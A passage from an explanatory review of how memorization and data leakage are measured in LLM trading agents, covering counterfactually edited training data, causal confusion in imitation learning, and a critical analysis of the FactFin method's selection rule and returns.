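False panels raised the rate of commitment about as much as real ones did. Across all 12 models, the difference between the fully false panel and the real one was −0.8 points, with a 90% interval from −4.5 to 2.7. The models could read the panels, since they made only one mistake in 859 answers when Aggarwal asked questions that a panel answered, such as whether an indicator was above 42.6.

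The average effect comes almost entirely from Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Three other models committed nearly every time whatever the panel contained, four never committed, and two responded only weakly to its contents. The effect also varies with the questions. On another set of cases, Haiku never committed, while Opus committed 86% of the time.

Aggarwal measured whether a model committed to a forecast, but did not compare the direction of its forecasts on real and false panels. A model may well have interpreted the false numbers correctly and based its forecast on them. One model justified its forecast by saying that Bitcoin was in a downtrend, citing indicators from the wrong date. It could not have detected that they were wrong, but it erred in treating such indicators, even correct ones, as enough to settle the question.

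In a related experiment on 40 cases, models committed 54% of the time with a full panel. These forecasts had a Brier score (the average squared error of the probabilities) of 0.281, which is worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by always answering "50%". When Aggarwal showed the models a panel that belonged to a different asset, they committed only 3.5% of the time. The models therefore accepted false evidence that looked right but rejected evidence that was visibly irrelevant, much as the shopping models mostly disregarded another person's history.

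An agent that responds to altered market histories may therefore just be trusting its inputs too readily. An agent that trades on every movement of a technical indicator would have a low PC and a high IDS, so it would count as less dependent on memory by the measures in *Profit Mirage*. It could still lose money on real data if the indicator predicts nothing. Wang found a mild case of this in his trading benchmark, where agents bought the shares with the most positive news but earned as much when he removed the headlines.

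In Aggarwal's main experiment, some decisions also stayed the same without any recall. Five of the 12 models made the same choice about whether to commit in all 72 of their cases with thin, full and partly false panels. One of them, Qwen3.7-plus, did so mostly because Aggarwal counted its unreadable replies as not committing. For the other four, q was 100% for this simple decision, measured on dates after the cutoff that no model could have memorized. q may differ for buying and selling shares, but this result shows that assuming a low q is unsafe.

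### When the right answer can be computed

Logic puzzles avoid the difficulty with q because a program can work out the answer to an altered puzzle. *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024) uses puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. If Ana says, "I am a knave and Ben is a knave," she must be a knave, because a knight could not say this. Her statement is therefore false, so Ben is a knight. If "and" is changed to "or", the statement would be true if Ana were a knave, so she must be a knight and Ben a knave. Changing one word reverses both answers, so a model that repeats the answer to the familiar version gets both wrong.

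The paper's memorization score combines accuracy on the original puzzles with a consistency ratio, CR. This is the share of the solved puzzles that the model still solves after a small change:

score = accuracy × (1 − CR)

If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles but only 45 of those 90 after the change, CR is 0.5 and the score is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, which is the share of all the puzzles that it solved only in their original form. A model that solves nothing scores 0 because it has shown no sign of memorization.

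The puzzle score rewards a model for being right both times, whether or not its answer changes, while PC in *Profit Mirage* penalizes it for giving the same answer both times. The puzzle score therefore never counts a correct, unchanged answer as recall. A high puzzle score can still have causes other than memory. For example, the change may make a puzzle harder, or a model that reasons unreliably may solve the original by luck.

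Aggarwal's questions about whether an indicator exceeds a threshold apply the same idea to financial data, since the right answer follows from the panel. They test reading rather than judgement, and the near-perfect results on them guarantee little about an agent's judgement. A tester could get closer to trading by giving the agent an explicit rule, such as "sell if the company's outlook is below its latest revenue", and then altering the outlook, so that the correct decision is known in every case. Wang's results suggest that agents can follow such rules. When he added a single rule about holding cash to the prompt, a GPT-based agent reduced its share in stocks by 30.3 percentage points, with a reduction in all six pairs of runs. If an agent broke the rule for NVIDIA in 2022 but followed it for an unknown company with the same figures, recall would be a good explanation. The test would not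 reveal how the agent decides when it has no rule.

*The Alpha Illusion* (Ye, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that reported alpha is not evidence that a trading agent is ready for use, and demands counterfactual robustness from these agents. A summary by harbourfrontquant, in *How Effective Are LLM Trading Agents?*, lists six minimum reporting protocols and a recommendation that language models extract information from news, company filings and transcripts, while separate quantitative models make the forecasts and other modules handle risk and trading.

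Such a division would make part of the altered-input test much easier to score. If an editor changes NVIDIA's revenue from $8.29 billion to $7.64 billion, the extraction step should return $7.64 billion. A reply of $8.29 billion would be strong evidence of recall, because that figure is nowhere in the file. The test is less clear when the language model judges a report's tone, since hindsight can influence that judgement without producing a wrong number.

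## Training on altered examples outside finance

Most of the evidence for training on altered examples comes from text classifiers trained between 2019 and 2021, which were far smaller than today's language models. Edited examples helped those classifiers judge film reviews but helped little on a harder task involving pairs of sentences. The most likely explanation for the weak result on sentence pairs also applies to edited market records.

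### Film reviews with the verdict reversed

Counterfactually augmented data pairs training examples with minimally altered versions that carry a different label. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid workers to edit about 2,500 IMDb film reviews, half of them positive, so that each gave the opposite verdict. The workers had to keep the text coherent and change no more than necessary. In one review, they changed a rating of 3 stars out of 10 to 8 and one of the "worst" scenes in a sports film to one of the "wildest". Workers spent about five minutes on each review and were paid $0.65 for it.

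Classifiers often rely on words that accompany a verdict but don't express one. In the film reviews, "horror" went with negative verdicts and "romantic" with positive ones. Workers had no reason to change these words when they reversed a verdict, so each word appeared in both a positive and a negative version of the same review and stopped predicting the verdict.

The table gives the percentage of reviews that each of two classifiers classified correctly. The linear one gives each word a weight. The other, BERT, is a language model from Google that was already trained on a large amount of other text.

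| Training reviews | Linear, original reviews | Linear, edited reviews | BERT, original reviews | BERT, edited reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,700 edited | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| 3,400 original | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
| 1,700 of each | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |

The last two rows are the fairest comparison because their training sets are the same size. Replacing half of the original reviews with edited ones raised accuracy on edited reviews by 33 points for the linear classifier and 9 points for BERT. Accuracy on original reviews fell by less than 2 points for each model.

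Some of that gain was inevitable because the same workers wrote the edited reviews for both training and testing. Results on text from other sources are more convincing. Kaushik and colleagues tested five kinds of classifier on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and tweets, and those trained on the mixed set did better in 14 of the 15 comparisons. BERT's accuracy rose from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp.

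BERT also distinguished edited reviews from original ones 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier could in principle learn one rule for real text and another for edited text. Developers who train on altered market records face the same risk, and edits to a famous company's figures would be easier to spot.

### No advantage on sentence pairs

Kaushik and colleagues also edited data for natural language inference, a task in which a classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. With the standard training set, a classifier that sees only the second sentence can be right 69% of the time, partly because words such as "no" are more common in contradictions. A trading model that decides correctly from the company's name and the date has a similar flaw.

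The edits weakened this shortcut by pairing the same second sentence with several answers. A classifier that saw only second sentences scored 60.2% after training on 8,300 ordinary pairs, but 44.0% after training on a set of the same size that included edited pairs. After training on edited pairs alone, it scored 32.4%, about the same as guessing.

However, breaking the shortcut did not produce a better classifier. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, Liu and Bowman, 2020) compares three versions of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. One was trained on the same 8,300 pairs, of which 1,700 were originals and the rest edits, one on 8,300 ordinary pairs, and one on the 1,700 originals alone. On sentence pairs from other kinds of text, the version trained on the edited set did better than the one trained on the originals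 alone, but no better than the one trained on ordinary pairs.

It did worse than both on a test that adds the words "and false is not true" to the second sentence of each pair, which introduces a negation without changing the answer. Huang and colleagues suspect that the edits had strengthened the link between negation and contradiction. They also found less variety in the edited set, since minimal edits repeat most of the original text. It contained about 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set.

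Comparing sets of equal size makes sense if, as Huang and colleagues assume, an edited example costs as much as a new one. The result is less discouraging for historical records, because nobody can collect more quarters of 2022, but a language model can cheaply edit the records of existing ones. If every real record contains the same shortcut, adding more of them won't remove it.

### Why partial edits teach neglect

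Joshi and He, in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain the mixed results with a small linear model. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Two features, x₁ and x₂, are robust, meaning that their relation to the label holds everywhere. A third, s, is spurious, so its relation to the label may change. With one number for each feature, and independent noise of variance 1 in each, the model is

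x₁ = ay + noise  x₂ = by + noise  s = cy + noise

For a share, y could be whether the price rises or falls, x₁ the company's earnings, x₂ its debt (scored so that less debt is higher), and s how strongly the company's name suggests a rise. An ordinary regression on unedited records gives the three features weights in the ratio a : b : c. The name gets a weight because it predicts the label in these data, as the other two features do.

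Suppose an editor reverses every label by changing only earnings. The edit that best fits the new label shifts x₁ by −2ay, to the typical value for the opposite outcome. The developer then trains on both the originals and the edited copies.

Half of the records labelled +1 are originals, and their debt score averages +b. The other half started out with the label −1 and kept their old debt score, which averages −b. The two halves cancel, so debt averages zero among the rises. It also averages zero among the falls, for the same reason, and so does the name. Earnings still average +a for rises and −a for falls. Debt is no longer correlated with earnings either, because the correlation in the edited copies is the reverse of that in the originals. The regression therefore gives

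weight on x₁ = a / (1 + a²)  weight on x₂ = 0  weight on s = 0

The regression stops using the name, as the developer wanted, but it also stops using debt, because it cannot distinguish a robust feature that nobody edits from a spurious one.

Whether this is a good trade depends on how much of the useful information the edits cover. Joshi and He set a² + b² = 1 and c = 1, and imagine a test in which s has become pure noise. A company's name is in roughly that position after the training cutoff. They measure error as the average squared gap between a model's prediction and that of an ideal model, which uses both robust features and ignores s. If m = a² is the edited feature's share of the robust signal, then

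error after partial edits = (1 − m) / (2(1 + m))
error with no edits = 1/6, or about 0.17

| Share of the robust signal that the edits cover (m) | Error after partial edits |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 |
| 0.8 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0 |

Editing does more harm than good when m is below 0.5. Joshi and He put the threshold at about 0.767, but their proof leaves out the correlation between the edited and unedited robust features, and including it gives 0.5. Partial edits help at lower values of m when the shortcut s is actively misleading. If s pointed to the wrong label in the test as strongly as it had pointed to the right one in training, the error with no edits would rise to 7/18, and editing would reduce the error whenever m was above 1/8.

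A model trained only on altered earnings may therefore learn to ignore everything except earnings. Suppose a developer takes real quarters, raises or lowers the earnings, reverses the answer, and leaves debt, interest rates and the share's valuation unchanged. Each level of debt then appears equally often with "buy" and with "sell". The agent would pass any test that edits earnings but might buy a profitable company that is about to default. This training would reduce the weight a large language model already gives to debt, though probably not to zero. The developer can avoid this by editing several drivers, sometimes separately and sometimes together, and adjusting the answer each time.

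### One kind of edit at a time

Joshi and He looked for the same neglect in the edited sentence pairs. They sorted the edits by type, such as inserting words, replacing single words or replacing whole phrases. They trained RoBERTa on 700 originals and 700 edits of one type, and tested it on every type. They trained the baseline on 1,400 unedited pairs. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

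| Training edits | Test: inserted words | Test: replaced words | Test: replaced phrases | Test: changed numbers | Test: negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9 | 75.2 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 |
| Inserted words | 79.3 | 67.8 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 |
| Replaced words | 68.6 | 79.7 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 |
| Replaced phrases | 76.4 | 77.1 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 |

Training on examples with inserted words raised accuracy on that type by about 4 points and lowered it on negation by 14. The negation test has only 80 examples, but the pattern also appears in the larger tests. Training on replaced phrases did the least damage, probably because they are the most varied type and include many smaller changes.

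Training on one type of edit did not always reduce accuracy on others. For a yes-or-no question-answering task, Joshi and He replaced 683 of the 9,427 examples in the usual training set with edited ones. Training on replaced words then improved accuracy on changed numbers from 61.0% to 70.8%, although no training edit was of that type. They also repeated the sentence-pair experiment with 7,000 examples, a tenth of them edited. The model trained on inserted words now scored 77.3% on negation, the same as the baseline. Keeping many unedited examples in the training set seems to preserve accuracy on changes that the edits do not cover, though it also made the benefit of the edits much smaller.

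Accuracy on text from other sources also rose as Joshi and He added more types of edit while keeping the total at 1,400 examples. Collecting more edits of the same few kinds was less useful, and beyond about 2,000 sentence pairs, ordinary examples did better. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) followed this up by having a language model make looser, larger edits to film reviews. In some settings, these were better training data than the minimal edits people had written.

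Better models also gained less from edited data. On text from other sources, BERT's score rose from 59.7% to 60.2%, well within the variation between runs, while RoBERTa's fell from 73.8% to 70.0%. RoBERTa had learned from more text beforehand and may already have used the features the edits were supposed to teach. Today's models have learned from far more text still, so the large gains of 2019 may not carry over to them.

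Edits can also introduce a new shortcut. Workers often created a contradiction by adding "not", so negation predicted contradiction more strongly in the edited data than in the originals. On the test with the added phrase "and false is not true", accuracy fell from 57.5% to 49.6%. The altered NVIDIA record in *Profit Mirage* carries a similar risk because its editors added comments such as "below expectations". An agent trained on many such records could learn to sell whenever it sees the phrase, without comparing any figures.

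### Rewriting doctors' notes

The closest trial with real historical records comes from medicine. Feder and colleagues, whose theorem on carers' writing styles appears above, tested the idea on discharge summaries written between 2001 and 2012 in a Boston hospital's intensive care units. Patients with certain conditions tend to see certain carers, so a classifier can use writing style to predict the condition, but one that relies on it does badly at a hospital with different staff.

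They estimated how a summary would have looked if another carer had written it. For a given patient, they found a second patient with similar drugs and laboratory results, who had started with the same carer but whose summary came from someone else. They converted each text into a list of numbers and calculated

estimated summary = patient's earlier note + (matched patient's summary − matched patient's earlier note)

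The term in brackets shows how the second carer's summary differs from an earlier note by the first. This is an identifier edit, so the training label remains correct.

Training on the augmented data improved the classifier's detection of medical conditions at hospitals outside its training data. Precision (the share of reported conditions that were correct) rose by more than 7 percentage points, and recall (the share of actual conditions that were reported) rose by more than 8. The augmented data brought no such benefit at the original hospital, where the link between carer and illness still held.

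In two smaller tests, the results depended heavily on the kind of rewriting. In one, the classifier had to find private details in notes from other hospitals. In the other, it had to predict restaurant ratings after training on reviews in which mentions of food happened to correlate with the rating. The F1 score combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100.

| Training data | Private details (F1) | Restaurant ratings (accuracy) |
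|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 66.9 | 64% |
| Originals plus generic rewrites | 66.5 | 62% |
| Originals, reweighted to break the link | 70.0 | 68% |
| Originals plus counterfactual rewrites | 71.9 | 75% |

Generic rewrites by a language model did slightly worse than no rewrites. Only rewrites that varied the misleading feature while matching on the others gave a clear gain. Reweighting, a simpler alternative, counts rarer combinations of writer and illness more heavily. In a simulation, it began to outperform badly made rewrites once there was enough data. The rewrites also depend on the drug and laboratory records capturing why patients see different carers.

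These results support training on market records with edited identifiers, such as the same earnings report under another company's name. They don't support training on edited earnings, because the medical rewrites didn't require anyone to guess what illness a patient would have had. The problem was also easier to fix in the medical classifier than in a language model being backtested. The classifier had learned from published medical abstracts and had no stored outcomes for these patients, so the rewrites only had to keep it from learning spurious correlations.

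### Controllers that copy the wrong cue

Learned controllers, such as programs that drive cars, are a closer parallel to agents because their actions affect what they see next. In imitation learning, a controller learns to copy an expert's recorded actions. If the recordings show a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes, the program can predict braking almost perfectly from the light. When the program drives alone, the light stays off until it brakes, so it may never brake.

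De Haan and colleagues identified this failure, called causal confusion, in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019). *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes its symptoms as low error on recorded data and poor performance once the controller acts on its own. A trading agent with excellent backtest results and poor live results has the same symptoms.

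*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) summarizes the three steps of de Haan and colleagues' proposed remedy. The developer first separates what the controller sees into distinct factors, then trains one controller that can act under any assumption about which factors are causes. With ten factors, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such assumptions. Finally, the controller acts in the environment, and the developer uses the results to identify which assumption works. De Haan and colleagues found causal confusion in natural tasks, but they validated the remedy only in simpler, artificial tasks that imitated the problem.

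An agent that only replays market history can't take the third step, because recorded prices don't respond to its trades. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* avoids the need for live trials by targeting one known cue, the expert's previous action. Experts often repeat their last action, so a controller can score well by copying it. A trading agent that learns from records of earlier positions could likewise learn to copy the previous position. Its decisions would then stay the same after many edits to the data, even if it had no memory of the outcome.

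*Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics* (Pitis et al., 2020) describes another method, which creates new histories by recombining recorded ones. For example, two balls rolling on a table don't affect each other while they are apart, so the method can combine the first ball's movement from one recording with the second ball's movement from another. The result is a history that could have happened, including its outcome. The method rejects a combination if the balls interacted in either recording or would interact in the new one. From 1,000 suitable moments, it could make up to a million combinations.

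Pitis and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, such combinations are causally valid even without a model of how the environment works. The method therefore supplies the missing outcome, but only for parts that are independent for a while. Shares rarely are, because they respond to the same interest rates and investors. Moving NVIDIA's good quarter into a month when other technology companies were collapsing would be like pairing two balls that should have collided.

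### When the model already knows the answer

A language model's stored knowledge can conflict with an altered record. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) studied such conflicts in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* by giving OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5 a premise and asking whether one event would cause another. Guessing would be right half the time. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 160 such questions with worked reasoning.

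| Premise | Example | Without fine-tuning | GPT-4o after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats known facts | Heavy rain causes flooding. Does it damage infrastructure? | At least 90% | At least 90% |
| Adds a new fact | Heavy rain makes Timmy eat vegetables. Does it improve his health? | 60–75% | About 90% |
| Contradicts known facts | Heavy rain makes deserts expand. Does it help cacti grow? | Near 50% | Slightly better |
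| Is irrelevant | Fatty food causes heart attacks. Does heavy rain cause flooding? | High, with GPT-5 almost perfect | Higher than before |

Yamin and colleagues call one error context-ignoring, in which the model answers from stored knowledge despite the premise. In the opposite error, context-overfitting, the model follows the premise even when it is irrelevant to the question.

Fine-tuning helped least with facts that contradicted what a model had stored, and lowering NVIDIA's revenue for May 2022 may create such a contradiction. It helped a lot with new facts, and giving the same weak figures to an invented company only adds a new fact. If trading decisions follow the same pattern, developers would do better to remove the company's name before editing its earnings.

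The evidence on contradictory premises has weaknesses, though. The standard prompt invited the model to "extrapolate beyond the given context", which could encourage it to use its own knowledge. Whether desert expansion counts as a cause of cactus growth is also debatable. The training set was small, at 160 examples, and more examples might have a larger effect.

To study training itself, Yamin and colleagues trained a small language model from scratch on a network of invented facts until it could combine two facts it had learned separately. They then fine-tuned it on hypothetical questions. One type is like asking which country the Eiffel Tower would be in if Paris were in Italy. Another is like asking the same question but supposing that New York is in Canada, which should not change the answer.

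The model quickly learned to repeat whatever place the premise named, which gives the right answer to the first question (Italy) but the wrong one to the second (Canada). It never did well on irrelevant premises, even though they made up a third of its fine-tuning examples. Ordinary forgetting does not explain the failure, because the same model perfectly learned a new way of writing out its answers. An agent that trains on altered earnings could similarly learn to rely on the most surprising figure in the file.

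The model did much better when the researchers mixed the hypothetical questions into its original training. Its accuracy then approached 100% even on the hardest type of question, and rose faster when a special marker preceded each hypothetical. But most people who build trading agents start from a finished model, so they can only fine-tune it. It is also unclear whether a result from such a small, artificial model would hold for a commercial one.

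### Problems with answers that a program can check

Fine-tuning might work better with far more examples, and computer code can supply them. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) argues that earlier tests overrated language models because they skipped abduction, the step of counterfactual reasoning that infers hidden facts from what happened. For example, a program with a hidden number k might return x + k if x is above 3 and x − k otherwise. It returned 7 when x was 5. To work out what it would have returned if x had been 1, a model must first infer that k is 2, then replace x and follow the other branch, which gives −1. If the question stated k, the model could skip abduction.

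The paper's training problems use only "if" and "else" conditions like this one, while its tests include loops and mathematical word problems. This difference can show whether a model has learned the reasoning or just the format.

Developers can train models on such problems in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce worked solutions, so it may pick up their style along with their logic. In reinforcement learning, it tries its own solutions and receives a reward when the result is right. *Executable Counterfactuals* describes reinforcement learning with large amounts of generated data as promising for this skill. Code suits reinforcement learning well because running the altered program gives the correct answer. An altered earnings report has no such program, so a developer would need a simulator or a hand-written rule to determine the answer.

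*Better Think Thrice* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a more recent method, double counterfactual consistency, which needs neither labelled answers nor training. It checks whether a model can carry out a causal intervention and predict a counterfactual result. A developer can have the model write several answers and discard those that fail the check. Lin and colleagues report that this improves performance on reasoning tasks for several families of models. But a model can be consistent and wrong, and the check doesn't remove any stored outcomes because, as with FactFin, the weights don't change.

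## Selecting trading agents with altered market histories

A developer can use altered histories without training a model, by having the model write many trading strategies and keeping the ones that respond to the altered data. FactFin works this way. In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues report that FactFin earned excellent returns in a year that GPT-4o could not have memorized, but they give little evidence that the altered histories produced those returns.

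### How FactFin works

FactFin describes the market on a given day by its prices, its news, and factors such as the RSI. A strategy is a program that takes these inputs and returns "buy", "sell" or "hold".

GPT-4o writes the first version as executable code. The prompt lists the only three kinds of input the code may use and gives some examples. The program might buy when the RSI is below 30 and the day's news is positive.

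Such a program needs numbers as input, so a retrieval component turns the news into sentiment scores and topic shares, which removes many identifying details. A story about NVIDIA's record quarter might become a sentiment score of 0.8 and the topic "earnings", which would fit hundreds of other days.

A method known as Monte Carlo tree search then improves the program. GPT-4o writes variants of it, then variants of those, and FactFin tests each one on market data and gives it a reward. To choose which program to develop next, the search calculates

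UCB = w/n + c √(ln N / n)

where w is a program's total reward, n is how often the search has tried it, N is how often the search has tried its parent, and c is 0.5. The first term favours programs that have done well and the second favours programs with few trials. Suppose the search has tried a parent ten times, one variant eight times with an average reward of 0.6, and another twice with an average of 0.4. Their values are 0.87 and 0.94, so the search tries the weaker variant next, in case its first two results were unlucky.

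Finally, a simulator alters the market data, for example by adding random noise to prices or adjusting the factors and the news. FactFin runs the program on the real and altered data and compares its decisions. It repeats the search and the comparison until the selected program stops changing.

GPT-4o's weights never change during this process, so the model still has whatever it stored about 2022 when it writes the next program. FactFin can only reject programs that seem to depend on that information.

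### The selection rule

FactFin chooses the program C with the lowest value of

α · PC(C) + β · CI(C) − γ · IDS(C)

As before, PC and CI are high when decisions and confidence stay steady, and IDS is high when the output probabilities move a lot. The weights α, β and γ set how much each measure counts, but the paper doesn't give their values. If all three weights were 1, the complete FactFin would score −0.21 on Apple, and HedgeAgents, an earlier trading agent from the same team, would score 0.95.

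The rule makes the final choice based only on how much a program's output changes, not on profit, and it gives a change in the wrong direction the same credit as one in the right direction. Profit presumably affects which programs are available to choose from, through the reward in the tree search, but the paper doesn't define that reward.

The three terms are also on different scales. PC and CI normally lie between 0 and 1, while IDS has no upper limit. If a program moves from 90% "buy" to 90% "sell", with the remaining probability split evenly, that case contributes a value of about 2.5 to the average behind IDS. A few large swings can therefore outweigh the other two terms in the rule.

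The paper defines a FactFin strategy as a program that returns a single action, so it is unclear what the program's confidence is. If confidence were the probability of the most likely of the three actions, it would always be at least one third. It could then change by at most two thirds, so CI would also be at least one third. But FactFin's CI is between 0.23 and 0.31 on all six assets tested, so confidence must mean something else.

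### Returns after the cutoff

Li, Zeng and colleagues tested FactFin on the period from July 2024 to June 2025, which starts nine months after GPT-4o's stated knowledge cutoff. They compared it with buy-and-hold and nine baselines: three language models adapted to finance, three single agents, and three multi-agent systems. The table gives the highest baseline return on each asset.

| Asset | Buy-and-hold return | Best baseline return | FactFin return | Buy-and-hold Sharpe ratio | FactFin Sharpe ratio |
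|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | −3.36% | 27.79% (FinAgent) | 36.70% | 0.05 | 1.22 |
| NVIDIA | 27.81% | 59.28% (TradingAgents) | 71.34% | 0.72 | 1.29 |
| Tesla | 57.88% | 115.09% (HedgeAgents) | 165.01% | 0.98 | 1.83 |
| BYD | 32.43% | 57.96% (HedgeAgents) | 84.24% | 0.96 | 2.09 |
| Tencent | 36.82% | 66.31% (HedgeAgents) | 81.37% | 1.12 | 2.31 |
| Bitcoin | 70.40% | 134.36% (HedgeAgents) | 171.46% | 1.10 | 2.03 |

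FactFin's return was on average 31.91% higher than the best baseline's in relative terms, so a rise from 27.79% to 36.70% counts as 32%. Its Sharpe ratio was on average 22.74% higher. According to the paper's introduction, FactFin's Sharpe ratios are 1.4 times those of the best baselines, but the gain was that large only for BYD.

These results are stronger evidence for FactFin than its leakage scores. GPT-4o could hardly have recalled prices from a year that began after its release. Market luck is also a poor explanation for the ranking. If all ten systems were equally good and the six assets were independent, FactFin would have about a one-in-a-million chance of ranking first on every asset. The assets are not fully independent, but the ranking would still be surprising.

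Exposure to a rising market doesn't explain FactFin's results either. FactFin did better than holding the asset in all six cases, which passive exposure can't do without borrowing. In *From Knowing to Doing*, by contrast, market exposure accounted for most of what trading agents earned, and no model showed positive skill at picking shares.

Li, Zeng and colleagues also tested five other models in place of GPT-4o. Average returns across the six assets ranged from 89.45% with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 101.69% with GPT-4o, while buy-and-hold averaged 37.0%. The paper doesn't give training cutoffs for the other five models. Four of them, all but Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were released during the test year, so some may have been trained on data from part of that year. Those four averaged 93%, compared with 100% for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so there is no sign that such data helped.

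Some evidence supports using PC to screen agents. The paper measured PC on dates before the cutoff, and the nine baselines weren't selected for a low score. On Apple, baselines with a lower PC tended to earn more after the cutoff, with a rank correlation of 0.77. On Bitcoin, the correlation was only 0.38. Part of the pattern comes from the three finance models, which mostly reacted little to the edits and traded badly, perhaps because they are weaker models. PC may still be a useful warning sign, even if it doesn't measure recall.

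### Where selection could inflate the returns

The most serious doubt about FactFin's returns is whether its tree search used the test year to reward programs. The paper doesn't state which dates the search used, and the dataset runs from January 2020 to June 2025, which includes the whole test year. If the search used only data from before July 2024, or only past data as it moved forward, the returns are a fair test. If it scored programs on the test year, choosing the best would have inflated the returns a lot. The best of ten unrelated, worthless strategies would have a one-year Sharpe ratio of about 1.5 on average, compared with FactFin's average of 1.8.

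The number of candidates matters too. In *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a developer who combines four prompts with three memory settings and runs each of the 12 configurations five times, producing 60 results. A developer who picks the best average chooses among 12 options, but one who picks the best single run chooses among more. Correcting a Sharpe ratio for this selection requires a record of what the developer tried and how much the results varied. The FactFin paper gives a search depth of ten but not the number of programs tested.

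Xu and colleagues reviewed 18 papers on trading with language models, including the papers behind five of FactFin's baselines. Their standard requires selection on data separate from the test data, or a correction for selecting on the test data, and at least three complete runs with the variation between them reported. None of the 16 papers it applied to met this standard. FinMem's developers, for instance, chose the attitude to risk that gave the highest return in the test period. The review did not include FactFin, but the FactFin paper has similar gaps, so these gaps are no reason to think FactFin is worse than its rivals.

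Li, Zeng and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars, although GPT-4o's output was partly random. They do not link to any code. They say in a footnote that the full prompts are in the appendix, but the appendix does not contain them. No independent replication seems to have appeared.

Trading costs are another uncertainty. The paper mentions "standard transaction costs and realistic slippage models" but doesn't report the rates or how often FactFin traded. This could matter because a program chosen for how easily its decisions change may trade a lot. Xu and colleagues cite a reproduction of TradingAgents on five shares over one year in which costs cut the Sharpe ratio from 0.43 to 0.22. *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings* (2026) notes that ignoring costs would do little harm to a ranking if they affected every strategy about equally, but that is unlikely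 here.

### Fewer matches than random choice

For the leakage test, Li, Zeng and colleagues built 50 altered scenarios for each asset, using dates before GPT-4o's cutoff. FactFin's average PC was 0.288, while the lowest PC for any baseline was HedgeAgents' 0.644 on Tencent. FactFin also had the lowest CI and the highest IDS on every asset.

FactFin uses these same three measures to choose its programs, but the baselines were not chosen by them, so FactFin was almost certain to score better. The dataset contains 229 to 279 altered scenarios per asset, and the paper doesn't state whether the 50 used in the test were kept out of the search. New scenarios would make the comparison fairer, but the test would still measure only how much the programs react.

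A PC of 0.288 is also suspiciously low. Choosing randomly among the three actions would give about one third, or more if some actions were more likely than others, so FactFin's programs kept their decisions less often than chance would predict. The gap could be random variation, since the standard error would be about 0.026 with 300 independent scenarios. But even a true value of one third would need explaining, because it would mean that the right decision changes in about two thirds of cases.

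Some edits, such as a clear collapse in earnings, should change a decision, but small random changes in price should not. To see how the selection rule handles such noise, suppose a deliberately arbitrary program trades a $200 share. It divides the price in cents by three, then buys if the remainder is 0, holds if it is 1 and sells if it is 2. Noise with a standard deviation of 1% typically moves the price by a hundred cents or more, so the new remainder is almost unrelated to the old one. The program has a PC of about 0.33, far better than any of the nine baselines.

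A program that buys after every rise and sells after every fall would do much worse by this measure. If daily returns have a standard deviation of 2%, the same noise changes about 20% of its decisions, for a PC of 0.80. The noise would change even fewer decisions made by a slower rule based on the 50-day average, so that rule's PC would be higher. Based on PC alone, FactFin would choose the program that reads cents over both of these.

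That program relies on neither memory nor any causal driver, though Li, Zeng and colleagues treat the two as opposites. PC's result is correct only in the narrow sense that the program doesn't rely on memory. A search that rewards change will tend to find such programs unless something else prevents it, and FactFin's high returns suggest that the reward for performance did, at least in part.

Researchers who study attacks on trading agents treat the same behaviour as a weakness. *AutoRedTrader* (2026) makes small changes to the sentiment, framing or emphasis of financial texts to find vulnerabilities in agents. An agent that reverses a trade because a news story uses a slightly gloomier word would count as vulnerable in that test, but FactFin's rule would reward it. Which interpretation is right depends on the edit, and the rule averages all the edits together.

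A developer could separate them. One possible score is

share of decisive edits followed by the right decision − share of irrelevant edits that change the decision

where a decisive edit is one that clearly turns a purchase into a sale, say. Random choice would score 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3, a program that always buys would score 0, and a perfect reader would score 1. This requires someone to know the right decision after each decisive edit, which is hard for real companies. A simulator such as the one Lu and colleagues built can compute it, but only for a synthetic market.

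### What the simulator adds

Li, Zeng and colleagues added FactFin's components one at a time and measured the results on Apple and Tesla.

| Components | Apple return | Apple Sharpe ratio | Apple PC | Tesla return | Tesla Sharpe ratio | Tesla PC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code writing only | 8.77% | 0.43 | 0.6213 | 78.42% | 1.22 | 0.6703 |
| With retrieval | 13.36% | 0.56 | 0.5529 | 104.38% | 1.44 | 0.5852 |
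| With retrieval and tree search | 28.12% | 0.99 | 0.4858 | 130.93% | 1.64 | 0.4927 |
| With the simulator as well | 36.70% | 1.22 | 0.3115 | 165.01% | 1.83 | 0.3427 |

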